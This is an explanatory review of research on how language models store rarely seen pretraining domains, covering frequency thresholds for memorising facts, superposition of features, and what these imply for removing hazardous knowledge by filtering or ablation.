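# Whether rare pretraining domains receive dedicated or shared network capacity

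## What it would mean for a rare domain to have its own capacity

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers make one mainly by pretraining, in which a program runs a very large body of text, most of it from the web, through the network and adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make each prediction slightly better. Nobody chooses each fact the network learns, so along with grammar and geography it learns some virology and something about how to break into computers. Developers may want to remove such knowledge or reserve it for vetted users.

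How hard it is to remove knowledge of a subject from a network depends partly on where that knowledge is stored. If pretraining stores a rarely seen subject in parts of the network that do little else, a developer can delete those parts and lose only that subject. Deleting them also damages what the network does with other subjects if the parts are shared. Plausible arguments for both outcomes start from the subject's rarity.

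### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. All layers therefore add to one running total, called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, for instance from the name of a virus to a later point where the model has to state something about it. The MLP processes each position separately. It contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons, and each one responds to some pattern in the incoming vector by adding its own fixed vector to the stream.

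The numbers in the stream are activations, which last only while the model processes a given text, whereas the parameters persist. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this passage is about viruses". It usually appears as a direction in the activations, and many neurons may contribute to that direction.

For each batch of text, training computes the loss *L*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. The gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss would change if any one parameter changed slightly. The simplest update is θ ← θ − η∇*L*, where θ is all the parameters and η is a small step size. A sentence about viruses will normally change embeddings, attention heads and neurons together, and no step of the procedure assigns a subject to particular parameters.

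Researchers test what part of a network does by ablating it, which means setting it to zero or to its average value, and measuring how the model's performance changes. To test whether the part is dedicated to one domain, they need to measure the loss both on that domain and on everything else. A high loss can still overstate how much knowledge the ablation removed, because an ablated model may give relevant words far too low a probability. For this reason, when Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*) ablated the part of a small bilingual model that they had reserved for Spanish, they fitted a correction to the model's output probabilities before comparing losses.

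### How small the shares are

OLMo 2 is a family of models with openly documented training data. Over 95% of its pretraining tokens come from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia, according to Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. Even mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the public web archive Common Crawl, by the subject labels in Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to train dual-use domains into separate parts of a network. They used about 40 million tokens for each domain and 16 billion general tokens, a ratio of 0.25%. They chose that mixture for the experiment, so it doesn't show how common those domains are on the web.

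A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. Forty million tokens is a few hundred books. The share can also change during training, so a subject that is rare over the whole run may be fairly common at the end. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion from a richer mixture, 7.37% of which was Wikipedia.

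There seems to be no published measurement of how much of any web corpus is hazardous text. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) write in *BioTIER*, a set of test prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that "only a tiny fraction" of biomedical research concerns matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, but they give no number. *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, a literature review, found that of 20,099 papers with the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract, 15 (about 0.07%) met the criteria for dual-use research of concern. But it also found that most of the dangerous work never uses the term, so this percentage is a poor guide to the literature as a whole, and it does not cover web pages.

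Classifiers produce larger figures. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier scored 4.7% of the deduplicated documents in the open corpus Dolma 3 as harmful. That figure covers harm of all kinds. An audit of 975 documents the classifier had rated severe confirmed the rating for 2.7% of them and found 61% benign, including source code and chemical safety data sheets. The audit did not look for harmful documents the classifier had missed, so the true share could be higher or lower than 4.7%.

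The fraction of documents a filter removes is not a reliable estimate of a domain's share of the corpus, because it depends on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered one web corpus for text close to biological-weapons topics. A keyword list removed 8.42% of the documents, and adding a classifier with a strict threshold brought the figure down to 0.94%. Multiplying the 8.42% figure by the keyword list's precision, the fraction of flagged documents that are on target, does not correct it. O'Brien and colleagues put that precision at 44%, which would give 3.7%, but precision depends on how common the target is, and target text made up over a third of their test set. The off-target documents in the test set also differed from typical web text. Many were biology papers, and the paper's figures imply that the list flagged roughly 69% of them all, compared with under 9% of the web corpus as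 a whole.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The amount of text this filter removes also depends on an adjustable threshold, and the paper does not report what share of the pretraining data is hazardous.

Counting terms is also an imperfect way to measure a domain's size. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 8.6 trillion tokens of data for the Swiss model family Apertus and compiled a list of 17 chemical terms to search for. The list includes war gases but also glycerine and nitric acid, so a match need not be hazardous. Calling the domain "small" is therefore an expert judgement, probably a sound one, and its actual size is unknown.

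### Four kinds of rarity

Suppose a fictional virus, the Tarnby virus, was first isolated from a bank vole in 1974. Several things about this fact could be rare.

- A token is rare if that particular string seldom occurs. "Tarnby" may not even be one, since the model probably splits the name into common pieces.
- A fact is rare if few texts state it in any wording. How often training presents it is its exposure frequency.
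- A passage is rare if one exact run of words seldom recurs, say the opening paragraph of the paper that reported the vole.
- A domain is rare if the whole subject, here virology, takes up a small share of the training text. That share is its mixing ratio.

The frequencies of a passage, a fact and a domain vary almost independently. If a hundred textbooks each stated the Tarnby fact in different words, the fact would be fairly frequent, but each passage would appear only once. A fact can also be common in a rare domain, such as that HIV causes AIDS, or rare in a common domain, such as the score of a lower-league football match.

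Exposure frequency and mixing ratio are the easiest pair to confuse. In one of Gu and colleagues' set-ups, 320,000 invented biographies supplied a tenth of a run of 32 billion tokens, and each biography appeared about 100 times. With 32,000 biographies at the same mixing ratio, each would have appeared about 1,000 times. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how often any single fact appears. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report raw counts instead of shares because they take earlier research to show that memorisation follows the number of occurrences.

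Domains also lack sharp boundaries. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. Similarly, a count of virology documents will leave out the virology in news reports and novels.

### Three senses of "dedicated"

To say that a model has given the Tarnby virus capacity of its own could mean three things.

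The most abstract sense is storage, meaning that the model uses some of its limited information capacity to hold the fact. Gu and colleagues define a model's effective capacity as the mutual information between the model and the distribution its data came from, which is roughly the number of bits the model retains about which of the possible distributions produced its data. If the virus was equally likely to have appeared in any of 64 years and any of 16 host species, storing the year and host takes log₂ 64 + log₂ 16 = 6 + 4 = 10 bits. This definition covers how much the model stores but not where, so the ten bits could lie in a handful of weights or in slight changes to millions of them.

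A fact has a location in the network when we can identify the parameters, neurons or direction that encode it, as when one neuron responds only to the Tarnby virus.

A developer needs to be able to delete a fact without changing the rest of the model. Dedicated capacity, in the strict sense, means parameters, neurons or directions whose removal harms one body of knowledge and little else. Shared capacity means parts of the model that several bodies of knowledge depend on.

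Storage, location and removability need not occur together. The model can store its ten bits about the vole diffusely across its weights, so that the fact has no location. It can have a Tarnby neuron and still not allow clean removal, because a second copy of the fact is stored elsewhere, or because later layers have adapted to that neuron's usual output, including its output when it is inactive. Shilov and colleagues guard against such dependence by switching off the reserved parameters while the model trains on text that they have labelled as unrelated to the target, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. A fact can also be removable without having a location, if some small change spread over every weight erases it and nothing else. And a model might answer "bank vole" having stored nothing about the Tarnby virus, because it knows that related viruses live in voles.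 There is then nothing specific to delete, and the model will keep giving the answer until its general knowledge of rodent viruses is removed too.

### Two opposing arguments

Call the first one the isolation argument.

1. Text on a rare subject takes part in few updates, and the activations it produces seldom occur in other text.
2. Few other updates therefore touch the parameters that respond to those activations.
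3. Whatever the rare text writes into busy parameters, other text overwrites before the subject comes round again. What it writes into quiet parameters stays.
4. Over a long run the knowledge collects in the quiet parameters.
5. A developer can delete those at little cost to the rest of the model.

The sharing argument runs the other way.

1. Capacity is scarce, and training spends it where it lowers the average loss most.
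2. A rare feature affects few predictions, so a neuron or a direction for that feature alone is a poor use of capacity.
3. Two features that overlap interfere mainly when both are present. A rare feature seldom is, so overlap costs little.
4. Training therefore packs rare features into space that other features already occupy, an arrangement known as superposition.
5. Deleting that space damages the other features.

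Both arguments rest on the observation that rare text seldom appears alongside other text. In the isolation argument, this means that nothing moves the rare material into shared parameters and keeps it there, while in the sharing argument it means that nothing separates the overlapping features. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the network has spare capacity. Isolation seems plausible when many parameters are little used, but a full network may have no such parameters available for the rare domain.

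The isolation argument also seems much stronger for facts than for domains. O'Brien and colleagues trained with batches of about 4.2 million tokens. At a share of 0.25%, an average batch would hold some 10,000 tokens of virology, so the domain would take part in practically every update, alongside other data. A fact that appeared 50 times over their 119,209 pretraining steps would turn up about once in 2,400 steps, so it would seldom interact with other updates.

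The sharing argument also has a weakness, in its third premise. If two features each appear in one text in 400 and do so independently, they coincide once in 160,000 texts, and sharing space causes almost no interference. But features of the same domain often occur together, as terms for viral proteins and host cells do. The argument therefore implies that a virology feature will share space more readily with something unrelated, such as a feature for medieval law, than with another virology feature. Removing virology would then cause damage in unrelated domains, where nobody would think to check.

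Neither argument covers what virology shares with other domains. Most of a virology paper is English, statistics and general biology, and a model presumably handles these with the capacity it already uses for them. Shilov and colleagues make the related point that many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. Rathi and Radford go further and take the poor record of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, as a sign that models are not organised in a way that allows precise removal.

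### Which premises are open to test

Most of these premises can be tested, though some more easily than others. To check the overwriting premise, a researcher can insert a text at a known step, track the loss on it, and look at which parameters still store it later. Comparing the gradients from rare and ordinary text shows whether they fall on the same parameters. To test scarcity, a researcher can vary the model size and the mixing ratio while holding other things fixed, as Gu and colleagues did with their biographies. Their theory assumes that a trained network makes the best possible use of a fixed capacity, but ordinary training may not get near that optimum. The claim that overlap causes little interference is easy to examine in toy networks, where the experimenter decides what the features are. It is much harder to examine in a large model, because nobody has a complete list of the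 features.

The two final premises lead to opposite predictions about how the loss on the domain and on everything else will change if a researcher deletes the parts of the network that seem to hold the domain. If the loss rises only on the domain, that is good evidence of dedicated capacity. A less selective effect is ambiguous, because the knowledge may be shared or the researcher may have deleted the wrong parts. If a training method forces a domain into its own parameters and deleting them harms only that domain, then separation is possible in a transformer, but ordinary pretraining may still not produce it.

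## How often a fact must appear before a model stores it

Whether a model stores a rare fact seems to depend mainly on how often the fact appears in training and how large the model is. If a model never stored the Tarnby fact, there is nothing to remove. Capacity here means storage, measured in bits.

By 2020, researchers had evidence that repetition helps a model store a fact and that facts compete with one another. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained a one-layer version of BERT, an early language model, on 800,000 invented facts that each appeared between 1 and 100 times. The model recalled almost none of the facts it had seen fewer than 15 times and about 80% of those it had seen 100 times. In another experiment, most facts followed a pattern, such as members of a group eating the same foods. When each fact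 appeared once, the model learned the pattern-following facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When the researchers repeated each exception ten times, the model learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the pattern-following facts fell to about 90%. The researchers tested only one tiny model size, so the cut-off of 15 can't be generalized to other models.

### Biographies mixed with web text

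Gu and colleagues trained open Pythia models on a mix of invented biographies and educational web pages, varying both the mixing ratio and the model size, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gave an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random so that a model could only answer from memory. Whenever a biography came up in training, a program shuffled its five sentences and picked one of five wordings for each. The test required a model to complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

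A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. When biographies made up 10% to 20% of the mixture, it got 0.4% of the answers right, no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 0.8% when their share was 25%, 7.3% at 30% and 58.1% at 45%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and then jumped to about 80% at a share of 40%. Model size had a similar effect. With the share fixed, accuracy was near zero for the smaller models and rose above 60% once the size passed a critical value.

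To test whether the models needed more training, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer at a ratio of 20%, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero. The 410-million-parameter model also had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 200 times.

The small model had enough room for the biographies. The five attributes of one person carry about 46 bits (15 for the birth date and between 6 and 9 for each of the others), so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits, not counting whatever it takes to recognise the names. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in models trained only on such facts, with 1,000 exposures per fact. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives 1 bit per parameter for 100 exposures. Even at the lower rate,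 a 70-million-parameter model could hold all the biographies nearly five times over, so the small model evidently used its capacity for something else.

### Why there is a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a well-trained model as the solution to a packing problem. The model can hold at most *M* bits about its data, and they assume training has allocated those bits to minimize average loss. Whether the model stores a fact then depends on how much one more bit would lower that loss if used for the fact, compared with web text.

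Take the fact first. Suppose that the year in which the Tarnby virus was isolated comes up in a fraction *f* of all predictions, and that 64 years are equally likely. One stored bit could record whether the year falls in the earlier or the later half of the range. That saves one bit of loss each time the year comes up, or *f* bits on average over all predictions. Each further bit is worth the same until the model has all six. If the training data contained nothing but facts of equal frequency *p*, the lowest achievable loss would therefore be a straight line that flattens out:

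*F*(*M*) = *C* + *p* · max(*H* − *M*, 0)

Here *H* is the total information in the facts and *C* is the loss that remains with unlimited capacity. There is no threshold in this case. A model with twice the capacity stores twice as many facts, until it stores all of them.

On web text, by contrast, a model learns the most useful regularities first, and later ones help less. Loss roughly follows a power law in capacity *M*, *C*′ + *A* · *M*^−α, where *C*′, *A* and α are constants. One more bit of capacity therefore lowers the loss by about α*A* · *M*^−(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows.

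Now mix the two, with facts making up a fraction *r* of the data. A bit spent on a fact is worth *rp*, which is that fact's frequency *f* in the whole mixture. A bit spent on web text is worth (1 − *r*) · α*A* · *M*^−(α+1). The best use of capacity includes the fact only if *f* is the larger of the two. For small *r* this gives a threshold frequency:

*f*_threshold ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues' theorem also explains why the change is so sharp. Let *M*₀ be the capacity at which the two values are equal. The ideal model stores nothing about the facts below *M*₀, but above it every extra bit goes to the facts until the model has stored them all at *M*₀ + *H*. Training longer on the same mixture doesn't affect the comparison, because it depends on how frequent a fact is relative to everything else in the mixture.

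Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.283 by fitting the loss of models of different sizes on web text. A model ten times larger should then have a threshold about 19 times lower (10^1.283). They also measured the threshold directly by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of differing frequency and finding, for each model size, the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which makes the reduction about 14-fold. That is fairly close for a theory based only on capacity, but the difference grows with the size ratio. For a model 100 times larger, the predicted reduction is about 370-fold, while the measured exponent gives about 200-fold.

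### Frequency per fact and the size of the domain

The threshold applies to each fact, so a domain's share of the text matters only through how many facts it is divided among. If all statements are equally long, the facts in a domain are equally frequent, and a model has a threshold of one statement in a million, then by the measured exponent a model ten times larger has a threshold of about one in 14 million.

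| Domain's share of text | Facts in the domain | Frequency of each fact | Smaller model | Tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | stores them | stores them |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | stores none | stores them |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | stores them | stores them |

The smaller model learns everything in the narrow 1% domain and nothing in the broad one. It also learns a domain a hundred times smaller than either.

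Gu and colleagues tested this by removing biographies from the training data. Their 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a ratio of 20%. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies, at the same ratio, accuracy rose to 23.5%. It reached 39.8% when they kept 56.25%, but fell to 1.2% when they kept 62.5%. The accuracies appear to be measured over the full set of biographies. If so, the model trained on a quarter of them learned nearly everything it was shown.

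The number of exposures alone doesn't determine whether a model stores a fact. With 56.25% of the biographies, each appeared about 89 times, or once per 360 million tokens. With 62.5%, each appeared about 80 times, or once per 400 million tokens. Yet in the longer run on the full set, the model learned nothing from 200 appearances of each biography, because they came only once per 640 million tokens.

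Stating facts briefly can also help a model store them, because short statements can be repeated more often within the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues added short records of name, birth date and occupation to a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. The records amounted to 30% of the original dataset's tokens, and with the mixing ratio unchanged, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A table of viral properties may therefore help a model store those properties more than a much longer review article would.

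The facts in a real domain differ in frequency, so larger models should learn progressively more of them, roughly in order from the most repeated to the least. A real domain will therefore not show the abrupt change seen with the biographies. Gu and colleagues make the same point about Wikipedia.

### Frequency and recall in ordinary models

Evidence from models trained on natural text is less precise, because nobody controls how often each fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured a fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. For English, the best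 simple rule predicted recall whenever the count was at least 108, and it was right for 82% of the facts.

English accuracy had reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose over the next 1.5 trillion, although the model must have had about eight times as many encounters with each fact by the end. This fits the idea that learning depends on how frequently a fact appears, not on its total number of appearances. The cut-off also roughly matches the one predicted from the 410-million-parameter model. A count of 108 in 1.7 trillion tokens is one document per 16 billion tokens, while scaling up the smaller model's threshold by the measured exponent gives one appearance per 10 billion. Some of this agreement must be luck, since a document can mention two things without stating the fact that connects them.

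Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested recall of scholarly references in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the references with an automated service. One of the researchers co-founded the company behind the service, and the others validated its verdicts independently. In the 16 models of conventional design and known size, recall quality rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithms of parameter count and of the number of works on the topic. These two factors together explained 60% of the variation in recall quality. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a gradual transition from made-up references to nearly verbatim ones between 90 and 1,248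 citations.

The direction of the effect fits the threshold theory, but its size does not obviously fit. With 50 times the parameters, the threshold should fall about 90-fold, but the median citation count fell only threefold. The median is not a direct measure of the threshold, because it depends on which papers each model listed, and citations only roughly measure how often web text mentions a paper. Gu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. Threshold popularity fell with model size in every family they examined, but at different rates. When they used the trend to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

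Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may encode all the facts in overlapping directions and fail to recall a rare one because interference from the others obscures its weak signal. Under the packing theory, the model never stored a fact below the threshold. Recall would improve with frequency and model size under both explanations, so recall data alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters to a developer who wants to be sure that the knowledge is absent.

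### How small models lose rare material

The packing theory describes the best final state but not how training reaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied that process in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by adding two artificial tasks, a comparison of arbitrary tokens and a form of modular addition, to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

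Smaller models learned something from each example, but ordinary text undid the change before the next one arrived. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept a task's overall frequency constant and grouped its examples into larger and larger clumps with longer gaps between them. Learning got worse as the gaps grew. They also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task, on the neurons most involved in that task. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a 20-million-parameter model, so ordinary text often shifted the task's parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was practically zero, with a spread of 0.02.

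This is good evidence for the overwriting premise of the isolation argument, at least in small models, but weaker evidence for isolation itself. Two gradients can be perpendicular and still change the same neurons, so the 1-billion-parameter model may have retained the task without dedicating neurons to it.

An experiment on pure memorisation gives another reason to distrust fixed exposure counts. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some far more common than others. Capacity grew in proportion to parameter count, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, which supports treating parameters as a stand-in for *M*. But the rarer strings needed fewer presentations, because the models mastered them later in training, by which time they had become better at memorising. In 12-layer models,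 a string ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped in a new set of strings, their largest one-layer model memorised some after a single presentation.

A model can also learn something and lose it again while the evidence is still in the data. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model of 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it continued prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she". It did so on 94% of test items by step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500, because it had come to favor the more common "he". Models trained on simple children's stories, where girls' names and "she" occur together far more often, kept using "she" in all nine runs. Public Pythia models showed the same rise and fall, but the fall was smaller in larger models and absent in those with 410 million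 parameters or more.

The outcome again depends on frequency and size, this time for a general rule instead of a fact. Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories directly, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. The rule weakened as the share of changed cases rose and disappeared when they changed every case. Accuracy on a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", fell from 96% to zero under the same treatment. When they added supporting sentences to the web corpus, the pronoun rule still collapsed, even at up to three times the density that had sustained it in the stories. The added sentences used different names from the test, so the model had to generalise from them, but a high frequency was clearly not enough. Li and Sreedhar had also preregistered a formula for the critical frequency, and its quantitative predictions failed. The exponent that Gu and colleagues found for biographies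 may not carry over to rules.

### Facts that appear only a few times

Models learn some facts after only a handful of appearances, which is the most direct challenge to the idea of a threshold. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or other entity in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on it. This let them count how often a subject and an answer appeared together in the training data between two saved versions of a model. The 1-billion-parameter model newly learned 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times in such an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

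Even one appearance per interval of about 650 million tokens is frequent by the standards of web-scale training, which makes the learning of rare facts less of a problem for the theory. The threshold that Gu and colleagues found for a model with 410 million parameters, scaled up to a billion parameters, is roughly one appearance per billion tokens. By that estimate, one appearance per interval should be enough, and the puzzle is why the model learned so few of these facts. Part of the answer is probably that training was short, at no more than 21.6 billion tokens, and that natural prose states facts less plainly than the invented biographies do.

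Two other results fit this account less well. The model dropped some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times per interval, which it would not have done if it used its capacity ideally. Gottesman and colleagues suspect that wording plays a part, since the model did better on frequent facts when the text named both entities instead of using "he" or "the team". Also, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters mainly helped with facts whose subject and answer shared at least 100 passages, and hardly helped with rarer ones. Smith and colleagues found that larger models do store rarer facts, but their models were much larger and had trained for much longer. The threshold is probably best read as a limit that models approach with long training, and it is a poor guide to models that have trained only briefly.

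Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, also gives a theoretical argument for why classifiers should memorise some examples they see only once. Suppose the data come from many groups, such as photographs of one bird species in one pose, and the group frequencies have a long tail. In a sample of *n* examples, many groups will appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency around 1/*n* and are likely to appear again, while others are so rare that they never will. A classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart from one example. If the groups with frequencies near 1/*n* together make up a fair share of the data, the best policy is to memorise every example that is the only one from its group, including those that will never be useful.

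By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label to the extent that training on that example raises the probability of predicting the label correctly:

mem = Pr[correct | trained with the example] − Pr[correct | trained without it]

Each one-off example (the only one from its group) that a learner fails to fit raises its expected error by at least the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates this increase for 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. It is about 0.47/*n* per one-off example, where *n* is the number of examples. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, so a learner that ignores them all has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

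Feldman, like Gu and colleagues, values a rare item roughly by how often it will come up again. But Feldman's learner can memorise the item without giving up anything else, whereas in the packing theory the same bits could have improved predictions elsewhere. The two theories are compatible if small models have to skip most one-off facts and larger models have room for more of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model may also combine rare items it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen.

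### Hazardous knowledge in larger models

If the threshold falls as models grow, a larger model will store hazardous facts that a smaller one trained on the same text does not. Testing a small model is therefore a poor way to find out what a large one will learn from a corpus. Gu and colleagues give the same warning about using small models to choose training data.

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to store a fact despite incomplete filtering. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the statements of a dangerous fact, so that its frequency falls tenfold. This may well push the fact below the threshold for a given model, but a model six or seven times larger, depending on the exponent, has a threshold ten times lower and would store the fact anyway. If the filter removes every statement of the fact, even a larger model cannot learn it directly from the training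 data, although it might still infer it from other things it knows.

Filtering could even backfire when developers fix a domain's share of the mixture, as they may do with curated data late in training. If they delete half the virology facts and fill the gap by repeating the other half, each remaining fact becomes twice as frequent. In the biography experiments, doubling the frequency was enough to take a model from learning almost nothing to learning a lot. Any hazardous fact that the filter missed would also be repeated, so the model would be more likely to learn it.

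How much capacity a model uses for a fact doesn't show where in the network the fact is stored. For small models, the results support the first premise of the sharing argument, that capacity is scarce. But by the same theory, a model stores a very rare fact only once an extra bit of capacity would help very little elsewhere. At that point, giving the fact its own space would also sacrifice little, so scarcity is a weaker reason to expect sharing in the large models that store the most about rare subjects.

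## Why rare features tend to overlap with others

A model that can store a rare fact may still be unable to keep the features involved separate from all others. In this section, capacity means dimensions. The residual stream of a large model typically has several thousand dimensions, and only that many directions can be orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. If the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. Most of what researchers know about superposition comes from toy networks.

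### Squeezing many features into few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress *n* features into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover them. Each input is a list of *n* numbers. The number *x*ᵢ, the strength of feature *i*, is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so a feature is active in a fraction 1 − *S* of inputs. The network computes

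*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the compressed version, with *m* numbers. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ that the experimenter assigns to each feature:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

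Before the ReLU, the output for feature *i* is

‖*W*ᵢ‖²*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with *W*ᵢ. If all the directions are orthogonal, the dot products are zero and there is no interference.

Without the ReLU, the network gives each of the *m* most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. The ReLU reduces the error that overlap causes. If feature *j* adds a negative amount to the output for an inactive feature *i*, the ReLU correctly sets that output to zero. A negative bias can also cancel small positive amounts, though it weakens the real signal too.

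### When a feature is dropped, shared or given its own dimension

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), analyzes this case for features that are either 0 or 1 and are independently active with probability *p*. If the network gives the dimension to one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, its expected error is *p*. It can also represent the two features in opposite directions, so that a positive value means one is active and a negative value means the other is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out, which makes both outputs wrong, so the expected error is 2*p*². Sharing therefore gives a lower expected error whenever *p* is below one half. For features active 1% of the time, the error is one-fiftieth as large.

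Suppose one feature in this example has importance 1 and the other has importance *I*. The loss is *pI* if the dimension represents only the first feature, *p* if it represents only the second, and *p*²(1 + *I*) if they share it. Sharing gives the lowest loss when *I* lies between *p*/(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.3, this range runs only from 0.43 to 2.3. At *p* = 0.01, it runs from about 1/99 to 99, so two features this rare will share a dimension unless one matters about a hundred times more than the other.

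Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a grid of such cases and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. They call the result a phase diagram, by analogy with the boundaries between ice, water and steam. In a larger network with five dimensions and 20 features of declining importance, the five most important features each had their own dimension when every feature was always active. When features were active less often, the network represented more of them by letting directions overlap, starting with the less important features. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest.

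Features also shared neurons more as they became rarer. In a version with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were active in at least half of inputs. When they were active in 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features still had their own neurons, while the next three shared two neurons. Below about 8%, every neuron represented several features.

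In all these experiments, every feature was equally rare. A feature that is rarer than its neighbours can lose its representation altogether. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active in 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. As one feature was made rarer, the other four moved towards it, leaving it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs of common features, and the network no longer represented the rare one.

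When feature directions form a pentagon, each overlaps positively with its two neighbours, so a feature produces some output for them even when it is the only one active. Representing a rare feature lowers the loss only when that feature occurs, but the error in its output raises the loss whenever a neighbour occurs. As the feature becomes rarer relative to its neighbours, the benefit shrinks while the harm stays the same.

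Sparsity across all features favors overlap, but a feature that is rarer than the others gets less space and, as it becomes rarer still, eventually none. Both effects apply to features of rare domains in a language model. Language models also have no importance weights. The nearest equivalent is how much a feature improves predictions when it is present, which may be a lot for a technical term that determines the rest of a sentence.

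These diagrams show the arrangements that training reached in very simple networks. Elhage and colleagues found that training often got stuck in an arrangement that was not the best one, and they consider it very unclear how far the results extend to real networks.

### Wider networks

The overlap in these networks comes from a shortage of dimensions, so one might expect a wider model to separate its features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) tested the effect of width in much larger versions of the toy model, mostly with 10,000 features, all equally important. They write Ē for the average number of features active at once.

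When all features were equally frequent, narrow networks still split them into two groups. Features in one group had directions of normal length, and those in the other had almost none. As the width grew, the represented group grew until it included every feature. Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature causes an error that depends only on how often the feature is active. Keeping it exposes it to interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks in proportion to the width. The balance tips in favor of representing everything at a width of roughly

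*m*\* ≈ Ē · log(*n*/Ē)

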